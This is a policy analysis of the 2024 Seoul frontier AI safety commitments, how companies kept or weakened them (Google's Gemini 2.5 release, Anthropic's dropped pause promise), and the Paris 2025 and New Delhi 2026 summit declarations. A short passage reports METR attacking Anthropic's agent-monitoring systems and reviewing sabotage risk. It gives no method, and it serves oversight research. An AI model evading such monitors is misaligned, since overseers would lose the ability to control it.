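In the pledge's strongest promise, at the end of paragraph IV, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, so a company that wanted to avoid stopping could set its thresholds very high. But the promise has no exception for a company whose competitors do not stop. It covers development as well as release, which matters because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could lose control of it, before it is released.

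A sentence in the preamble may weaken these commitments. The companies wrote that, "given the evolving state of the science in this area", their approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", as long as they disclose the changes publicly and give their reasons. This flexibility is sensible if it lets a company replace a poor test with a better one. But the sentence refers to the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and paragraph IV contains the promise to stop, so on a broad reading a company could drop that promise simply by explaining why. The narrower reading is more natural, because the companies gave scientific progress as the reason for change and because the broad reading would leave the promise with very little value.

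### Who published a framework

By the time of the Paris summit, nine of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver had published theirs earlier, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. xAI had only a draft, and its full version is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline.

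The remaining six had nothing that fits the pledge. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing AI rules but had not included a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework. Of the four later signatories, Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not when METR compiled its list.

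In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still counted published frameworks from only twelve of the twenty signatories. Mistral and Z.ai had not published a framework by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine leading developers by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies give safety frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, so it may have a framework that outsiders cannot read. However, the signatories promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks.

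A published framework can also omit what the company promised. METR recorded which common elements each of the twelve frameworks contained. All twelve described safeguards for releasing models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Paragraph IV of the pledge covers both, but only six frameworks did: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By this count, fewer than a third of the signatories had written the pledge's central promise into their own rules by the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since changed its policy.

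Companies must then carry out the measures they publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's records for 2026, Anthropic and Meta had put most of theirs into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on theirs. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own survey response.

### How reviewers graded them

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework on time. The group also found that all the companies' risk thresholds were vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

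The most detailed review is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

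Those scores are very low, but the standard is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and the reviewers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their comparison between companies is more informative, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median.

Companies could gain more by copying one another on governance than on measuring and evaluating risk. A company that adopted its peers' best governance practices would score 75%, while the median is 20%. Only Anthropic had documented anything like an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. A company could fix these gaps quickly by borrowing from other industries. On measuring and evaluating risk, a company that adopted all its peers' best practices would score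 only 28%. Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, a question the governments also failed to settle.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a careless company with a thorough framework would score higher than a careful one with a brief framework. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

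The Future of Life Institute used a different method for its July 2026 index. It collected evidence on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and sent the nine companies a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute did not set fixed weights for the indicators, so the grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement.

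The table sets those grades beside scores that SaferAI published earlier in 2025, which TIME reported.

| Company | Published framework | SaferAI score for risk management, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 35% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | Yes | 22% | C- |
| xAI | Yes | 18% | D |
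| Z.ai | No | – | D- |
| Mistral | No | – | F |

The two sets of results agree closely on the order but are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute based its safety-framework indicators on SaferAI's and also used SaferAI's evidence. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its graders share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. A panel more sceptical of those risks might have graded the same evidence more generously, but it would still have found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

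Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers can build in the safety controls they need. That argument concerns who should apply the safeguards, but it does not explain the missing framework, because the pledge has no exception for open-weight developers.

Some of the graders' criticisms apply to promises in the Seoul text. Under paragraph VI, companies promised to assign roles and responsibilities, yet OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind can halt a release without its executives' agreement. Under paragraph VII, companies promised to share sensitive information with trusted bodies "as appropriate". OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to report serious incidents to any outside body. Neither company has clearly broken the pledge, mainly because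 the wording is so loose.

### Google and the missing safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and let anyone use it for free. The company described it as its most capable model yet, but published no model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the card was missing because the release was "experimental". A few days later Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken both the Seoul pledge and promises it made to the White House in July 2023.

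Google published a model card later in April. A fuller version at the end of the month mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

Fortune (2025) reported that 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. The letter, which PauseAI UK (2025) organised and addressed to the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, calls the release "a troubling breach of trust" and relies mainly on paragraph VIII. The signatories asked which outsiders had tested the model and whether the British government's AI Security Institute was one of them. They also asked for a firm timetable for publishing safety evaluations of future models. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated the commitments as optional.

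Google denied the charge. "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", a spokesperson told TIME, and said that the British institute and other outsiders tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. But Google also said that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after releasing it.

The wording gives Google a partial defence. Google promised to assess risks before deployment, and says it did. It did not promise to give any government early access, since companies only have to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII sets no deadline, so Google could argue that its reply to a journalist five months after the release gave the necessary explanation.

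Google's "experimental" label is a much weaker defence. The companies made promises about models they "develop and deploy", with no exception for experiments, and a model that anyone can use for free is plainly deployed. Paragraph VIII allows a company to involve no outsiders, but the company must say so. Google said nothing about the British institute's role for months, even when reporters asked. The parliamentarians were right that this silence defeats the purpose of the paragraph, because people who want to know whether a model is safe need the answer when they start using it.

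No body existed to settle the argument. The pledge has no complaints procedure, and neither Britain nor South Korea had reserved the right to rule on a breach. Britain was not even Google's "home government" under the pledge, which defines that term by where a company has its headquarters. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent Google, which signed the pledge, is American.

Some commentators thought Google was an odd target because xAI and Meta published less about their tests. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google did some good safety research but scored poorly because it made few firm commitments in its policies.

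### Anthropic and the promise to pause

The argument over Anthropic concerns a promise that the company made and later withdrew. The original version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, divided models into levels by capability and set out the safeguards each level would need. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. This promise was stricter than most rivals' and closely matched the one that all sixteen companies made in Seoul eight months later.

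On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped that commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic does not commit to follow the industry recommendations on its own. The institute's graders say Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors are doing.

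Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted to keep what had worked while making its decisions more transparent and accountable. One of its executives told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor). A board member wrote that the company preferred a more flexible response over binding itself in advance.

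There is a serious argument behind this. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and the developer that stopped will have less money for safety research and less influence over the rules. A lone pause could leave the world no safer. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, none will stop.

The Seoul pledge was one answer to that difficulty. Anthropic's commitment was no longer unilateral after May 2024, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all made the same pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. Anthropic could reply that this answer failed. Several signatories never published a framework, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, and nobody can penalise a company that breaks the pledge. These criticisms are fair, but Anthropic weakened the pledge further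 by leaving it.

On the more natural reading of the Seoul pledge, Anthropic has abandoned part of what it signed, although it has not clearly broken the pledge through its conduct. There is no public evidence that it has developed or released a model that it judged to be above its own thresholds. But paragraph IV also requires a company to set out processes for going ahead "only if" it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and a policy that lets it take account of competitors is hard to reconcile with those words. Anthropic did announce and explain the change, as the sentence about evolving approaches requires, but that sentence allows for changes in the science, and Anthropic's explanation was largely about competition.

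The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely went further and concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some decided that they could not rely on any AI company's safety promises.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or withdrawn their commitments to pause, and that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One grader thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither company has defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. The companies' New Delhi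 pledges cover usage data and languages and do not address pauses.

### What an outside reviewer can see

The new policy is stronger in one respect. It requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and sets rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. This goes well beyond the commitment to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the latest.

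METR has carried out several of these outside checks. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That month it also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In May it published a review of what Anthropic had written about the risks of automating AI research.

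The three-week exercise is relevant to paragraph IV, under which a company may go ahead if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If the company relies on monitoring to keep that risk down, weaknesses in the monitoring make its judgement less reliable. Someone with only Anthropic's public reports could not have run such an exercise.

METR has some ties to the companies it examines. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it says they have given it access to their models and free use of them for its research. Such ties could make a reviewer reluctant to offend the companies, though METR has publicly reported finding vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems. A larger limitation is that METR can only advise. Anthropic may reject its findings and release a model anyway, and under the Seoul pledge it would at most have to give the public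 an explanation.

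## The Paris Statement of 2025 and the refusal of the United States and Britain

In Seoul, governments and companies had treated the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 as a deadline for their work on safety. France and India, the co-chairs, made safety one subject among several, alongside access to AI, jobs, energy and the public interest. The United States and Britain declined to endorse the joint statement.

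### Why the agenda grew

In *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), France's foreign ministry, the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères, said the summit was meant to show what AI could do for society and the economy, and that France had tried to widen the discussion beyond risks. The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, international governance, trust, innovation and culture, and the future of work. Safety came under trust, along with fraud and deepfakes. The ministry counted 28 heads of state and government, 468 company leaders and 500 representatives of civil society, whereas about 150 people had taken part at Bletchley.

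France also had commercial reasons. The ministry describes its work on AI as helping French companies compete abroad and shaping standards that favour them. Around the summit, investors announced more than €109 billion for AI projects in France, including €50 billion from MGX, an Emirati fund, for a campus and data centre. France had little reason to dwell on the dangers of AI while it was seeking investment on that scale.

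Another motive was fear of depending on a few foreign companies. Martin Tisné, France's envoy for public-interest AI, thought AI could either concentrate power in a few firms or spread it through open models. He told Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, that countries other than the United States and China were "more in the same boat" than they realised.

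India's motives are less well documented, but its choices fit the wider agenda. It helped found the public-interest platform launched in Paris, and it named its own summit, held a year later, the AI Impact Summit.

### What the governments wrote

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet has six paragraphs and covers only civilian uses of AI. Its signatories "affirmed" six priorities:

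- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that it is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and growth
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

A government that affirms a priority agrees that it matters but does not promise to act on it. The more concrete passages come afterwards. The table uses the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

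| What the governments wrote | Who would act | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| "Founding members have launched" a platform for public-interest AI | Nine governments | Current AI, a foundation that had made its first grants by mid-2026 |
| Their talks on energy led to "welcoming" an observatory on AI's energy impact | The International Energy Agency (IEA) | The agency announced a launch date in April 2025 |
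| They "recognize the need" to know more about AI and jobs, through a network of observatories | Nobody in particular | France's labour ministry took charge of following up the summit's projects on work |
| They "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI | UN members | The UN appointed the panel in February 2026 and held the dialogue in Geneva that July |
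| They will "keep addressing" risks to information integrity and "continue the work" on transparency | All signatories | Too vague to check |

The promise about the UN has the strongest verb, and governments kept it, but it was not new. As the signatories acknowledged, the UN General Assembly had already adopted the plan for both bodies in the Global Digital Compact.

The Élysée's French translation made one promise look firmer. In it, the talks on energy led to "creating" the observatory, whereas in the English original the governments only welcomed the observatory.

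The passage on safety is three sentences long. The governments wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on AI safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". Then they turned to information integrity and transparency.

The word "risks" appears only in that last sentence, where it refers to risks to information integrity. British officials had deliberately left misinformation, among other subjects, out of the Bletchley summit. The signatories did not mention the dangers that governments had stressed at Bletchley and Seoul, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. They also did not mention the missing thresholds or the International AI Safety Report, although the report's first full edition had come out the month before.

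### Who signed

The official list has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. It includes all 27 EU countries and China, which had endorsed none of the government texts from Seoul. The EU countries' delegations had approved the text as a non-binding instrument on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), so most of the drafting was over before the leaders met.

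Published counts of signatories differ because reporters and officials counted different things at different times. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58, the number of countries. The EU and the African Union bring the list to 60 names. The Law Gazette reported 60 national governments plus those two bodies, apparently counting the bodies twice.

The day after the summit, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) reported, citing the Élysée, that 61 countries had signed. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* also counts 61 countries and adds the two regional bodies to reach 63 signatories. The extra three most likely signed late. By May the French foreign ministry was counting 64 countries and international organisations.

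The longest list, with 73 numbered entries, is in another version of the Élysée's release, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The entries include the UN, the OECD, GPAI, a European consumer organisation and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing, so the list gives the wrong number of countries.

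Of the 58 countries, 36 were not among the 28 that first endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but 21 of those 36 were EU members, and the EU had already endorsed the Declaration as a bloc. Of the other 15, New Zealand had joined the Declaration in October 2024, and the rest included South Africa, Senegal, Morocco, Thailand, Kazakhstan and Uruguay. The United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were among the original 28 but were missing from the first Paris list.

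### The American refusal

The United States gave no official reason for not signing the statement, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The best evidence of its reasons is the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February, three weeks into Donald Trump's second term.

Vance told the audience that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he associated with the earlier summit at Bletchley (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*).

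Vance set out four priorities, listed in Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025): keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and pursuing growth that favours workers. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the second as a rebuke to the hosts. On jobs, he said that AI "will never replace human beings" and would make people more productive, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*.

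Vance also warned about cheap technology from authoritarian states. He said that buying it "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that seeks to seize its information infrastructure. DW linked the remark to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that had released a free reasoning model the month before.

Vance's speech shows the administration's general outlook more clearly than its objection to the Statement. The Statement does not call for strict regulation and contains very little of the safety talk that Vance mocked. The administration more likely disliked other parts. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentions reports that the United States had questioned the wording, and highlights the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". The references to gender equality, market concentration and the UN's role would also have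 been awkward for a government with Vance's priorities. But the administration did not say which words it could not accept, and a year later it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

### The British refusal

A British government spokesperson told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that Britain agreed with much of the text but did not sign because it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated this almost word for word in July. She added that Britain had signed agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

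The American and British governments appear to have refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vance wanted less talk of safety and governance, while Britain said it wanted firmer answers on governance and security. Downing Street denied following Washington, and The Independent quoted a spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US".

Many in Britain were unconvinced. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), thought the refusal damaged the standing of Britain, which had started the summits. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the decision might be more a signal to the market and trade partners than a major change of policy.

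Britain's description of the text is accurate. The signatories did not explain how global governance would work, and they left out the cyber and biological dangers that Britain had made central to the Bletchley summit. It is less clear why this was a reason to refuse. Britain had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which also left most decisions to each government, and signing in Paris would have created no legal duty. The government could have signed and said publicly that it wanted more on security. It may have had genuine doubts about the text and also wanted to avoid splitting from Washington, but its motives cannot be established from its public statements.

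### Current AI and its money

The public-interest platform was the largest new project in the Statement. It opened on 11 February 2025 as a foundation called Current AI, with $400 million in announced funding. According to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), the money came from the French government, other governments, Google, Salesforce and several American philanthropies. The French foreign ministry gives the sum as €400 million, apparently an error in the currency. The foundation hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

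Unlike the Statement's list of founding members, the foundation's list of partner countries includes Switzerland and omits India. The foreign ministry later reported that ten governments, including India, had signed a charter supporting the project. Signatories did not necessarily contribute money. France's €100 million is the only government contribution whose size has been widely reported.

Tisné wanted the money to go mainly into data. He argued that the public datasets needed for work such as medical research were scarcer than computing power, and that governments often held them but had not made them accessible. The foundation also planned to support small specialised models, open-source tools and audits of AI systems.

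The foundation has been slow to make grants. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reported in July 2026 that commitments exceeded $400 million, hardly more than at the launch. The foundation had made its first grants only the month before, giving four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon a total of $3.2 million, less than 1% of the money pledged. That total excludes the foundation's spending on staff and its own products. There appears to be no public figure for its overall spending or for how much of the pledged money it has received.

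Ayah Bdeir, the foundation's chief executive, told reporters that "scale is not always the measure". That is a fair defence of its grants for datasets in languages that large companies neglect, including more than 50 African languages. It is a weaker defence of a foundation that calls itself a "public option" for AI, because an alternative to the biggest companies' products has to reach a great many people.

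The foundation does have some products. It worked with the Indian government's language unit to make a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In Geneva in July 2026 it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks. The chatbot runs on Apertus, a Swiss model, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. The foundation also published a catalogue of open-source AI that covers 421 products in detail. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the data behind the catalogue more exciting than the catalogue itself.

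### Energy, work and new members

The energy observatory had the advantage of belonging to an established organisation, the IEA. At the summit, the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, announced that the observatory would launch on 10 April 2025 to collect data on AI's electricity use and track how the energy industry uses AI, Climate Action reported. Better data would help governments plan power stations and grids. But the Paris signatories did not promise to fund the observatory, limit AI's energy use or make companies disclose it.

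The separate coalition on sustainable AI grew from 91 partners at its launch to nearly 140 by May 2025, and the number of countries in it rose from ten to fourteen.

The signatories wanted the network of observatories on work to help anticipate how AI would affect workplaces, training and education, but they gave it no budget, host or deadline. The network would be useful only if countries collected comparable figures, and the signatories did not agree on what to measure. By May 2025 France's labour ministry was holding webinars on the subject and tracking the summit's other projects on work.

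GPAI's ministers also met informally in Paris, where seven countries said they were interested in joining: Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda. Only Malta has since become a member.

### Whether Paris abandoned safety

Critics thought that in Paris governments gave up on the purpose for which Britain had started the summits. The text of the statement supports much of that criticism. At Bletchley, governments had called the potential harm from frontier models "catastrophic", and in Seoul they had planned work on severe risks. In Paris they took neither effort further. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, described the text as building on the two earlier summits, but that is generous because the text mostly just praises them.

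The case for the Paris summit is that most countries have little influence over frontier models but will live with AI's effects on work, energy and public services. Trade unions and campaigners had complained in 2023 that the Bletchley summit neglected workers and present harms. France gave those subjects their own place on the agenda and invited far more of the people concerned. Some safety work also continued outside the summit statements, through the testing institutes and the scientific report.

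That is a good reason to add subjects, but it does not explain why the governments dropped the old ones. Twenty-two of the original Bletchley countries, including China, were on the first list of Paris signatories. They had already accepted the earlier wording on catastrophic harm, so repeating a sentence of it would not have committed them to anything new. Some of the newer signatories might have objected, but there is no public evidence that they did. The French organisers had made plain that they wanted to talk about other subjects.

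## The New Delhi Declaration of 2026

A year after refusing the Paris Statement, the United States and Britain endorsed the declaration from the next summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. China, Russia and the EU endorsed it too. No earlier summit text had the support of all five, and Russia had never endorsed one. India won this support with a text that commits governments to almost nothing and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

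### What India wanted

India was the first host from the global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its government wanted to talk less about who builds the most capable models and more about how to use AI in clinics, schools, farms and public offices. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), describes this approach as a "third way" between the competing visions of the major AI powers.

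Indian officials organized the summit around three themes, called sutras (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, called chakras. More than 100 countries were taking part in the groups shortly before the summit, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2026). The Declaration's structure largely follows the groups, with one short passage on each group's subject and the projects that came out of it.

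India also wanted the summit to attract a large crowd and investment. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000, while Singh and colleagues put it at 600,000. Brookings staff who attended thought the summit was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Nolan reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics minister, said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. That looks optimistic, because the two largest pledges, from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, total $210 billion, but Reliance's is spread over seven years and Adani's runs until 2035.

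### Ninety countries and a late text

During the summit, Vaishnaw predicted at least 70 signatories, but governments had made few details of the text public, according to TIME. Observers expected the Declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday.

The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs now publishes has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas. Early reports gave lower figures because governments were still joining. The first official count, on 21 February, was 88, which Vaishnaw said comprised 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration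 on AI Impact* (2026). One more country must have joined later to bring the total to the current 92. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries plus the two organisations, so they count the organisations twice.

The list includes Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and the United States. Of the 28 countries that first endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

### Seven pillars, one pattern

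The Declaration is under a thousand words long, and most of it is organized under seven headings, which India called pillars. Under each heading, the governments state a goal and then acknowledge a related voluntary project.

| Pillar | The goal | The project | How the governments refer to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Affordable access to what countries need to develop and use AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note" |
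| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption of AI, including open-source applications "where appropriate" | Global AI Impact Commons | "Take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Secure, trustworthy and robust systems | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | "Recognize the development of" |
| Science | Fewer barriers to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "Take note" |
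| Access for social empowerment | Collaboration that helps people use AI | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "Take note of the development of" |
| Human capital | Skills, training and public awareness | Guiding principles on reskilling and a playbook on the AI workforce | "Take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy-efficient and affordable systems | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure | The principles "would guide us"; "take note" of the playbook |

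Nearly all of this wording is among the weakest used in diplomacy, and none of the seven passages contains a deadline, a sum of money or a task for any government. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. In the preamble, the governments wrote that they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, but no outsider could show that they had failed to do so.

The declaration requires little change from governments, as its passage on energy shows. India has signed the guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI, which support measuring how much energy and water AI systems use. But according to Singh and colleagues, India's rules on environmental impact assessments do not explicitly cover data centres, and its efficiency guidelines for them are only advisory. They expect the country's data centre capacity to grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by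 2030, with many of the sites in cities already short of water. India could add this capacity under its existing rules without contradicting anything it endorsed at its own summit.

### What the governments left out

The New Delhi Declaration does not repeat the warning governments gave at Bletchley of "catastrophic" harm from frontier models. It does not mention frontier AI, biological weapons, models that escape human control, testing before release, or the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had planned to work on. Nor does it mention the International AI Safety Report, although Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition in New Delhi. It does not name any of the three earlier summits, although governments in Paris had praised the two before theirs.

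The declaration also does not mention human rights, which governments had referred to at Bletchley, or address who owns the resources that it says countries should be able to afford. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. The governments called for wider access to this infrastructure without saying who would provide that access or at what price.

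The New Delhi Declaration refers to security where earlier texts referred to safety. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris Statement and none in the New Delhi text. The security of an AI system usually means protection against people who want to break into it, tamper with it or steal it. Safety also covers harm that the system does when nobody has attacked it, such as giving a customer dangerous medical advice or taking actions that nobody authorised.

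The change in wording came late. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons". The Declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI", and its Trusted AI Commons appears to be the same proposal renamed. It is not publicly known who asked for the new wording. According to Singh and colleagues, India had not pushed to include safety in the Declaration. However, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw spoke at the opening of placing "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI". The United States is a plausible source of the change, given its delegation's public statements.

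### Why rivals could accept the same words

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the other delegations, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Six years earlier, he had publicly argued for joining GPAI, whose ministers also met in New Delhi that week. He now argued that rules for AI must suit particular people and therefore "must be local". He said that policies built around safety and "speculative risks" protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy.

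Kratsios welcomed the summits' move from safety to action to impact, but suspected that the new names were "cosmetic". He also warned governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". The US government then endorsed the declaration, although it is largely symbolic itself. Brookings takes the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That reading is reasonable, and the wording made the declaration easy to endorse. The governments promised to respect national sovereignty and referred only to "appropriate policy frameworks", a phrase that covers both the EU's AI Act and having no AI law.

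The summit was useful to the United States in other ways. Kratsios used his speech to offer American chips, cloud services and models to countries that want "sovereign" AI, along with new financing and a corps of technical volunteers. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. Refusing to sign India's declaration would have been awkward alongside both the offer and the new partnership.

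Kratsios promised partners infrastructure that they would own and control, but a country that owns its data centre can still lose access to a model that runs on someone else's servers. Anthropic's customers lost access in this way in June 2026, four months after the offer, when American export controls took effect.

China's reasons are less well documented. Few Chinese delegates came, because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. The declaration nonetheless suited Beijing. It includes the respect for sovereignty that China regularly asks for and the interest in open-source AI that its vice-minister expressed at Bletchley, and it omits the language on "democratic values" that leaders used in Seoul. Russia could accept it for much the same reasons.

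Britain's signature is the hardest to reconcile with its record. It had refused the Paris text as too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, yet the New Delhi text has even less on governance. On security, the governments wrote only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If those had been Britain's real objections, it should have refused again. This time the United States was signing too, which strengthens the suspicion that Britain refused in Paris because it did not want to break with Washington.

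### The Charter and the two Commons

The Declaration mostly points to other projects, so much of its value depends on what those projects turn out to be. *Key Outcomes*, a page from IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, lists a dozen outcome documents, including the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and a framework for the Trusted AI Commons.

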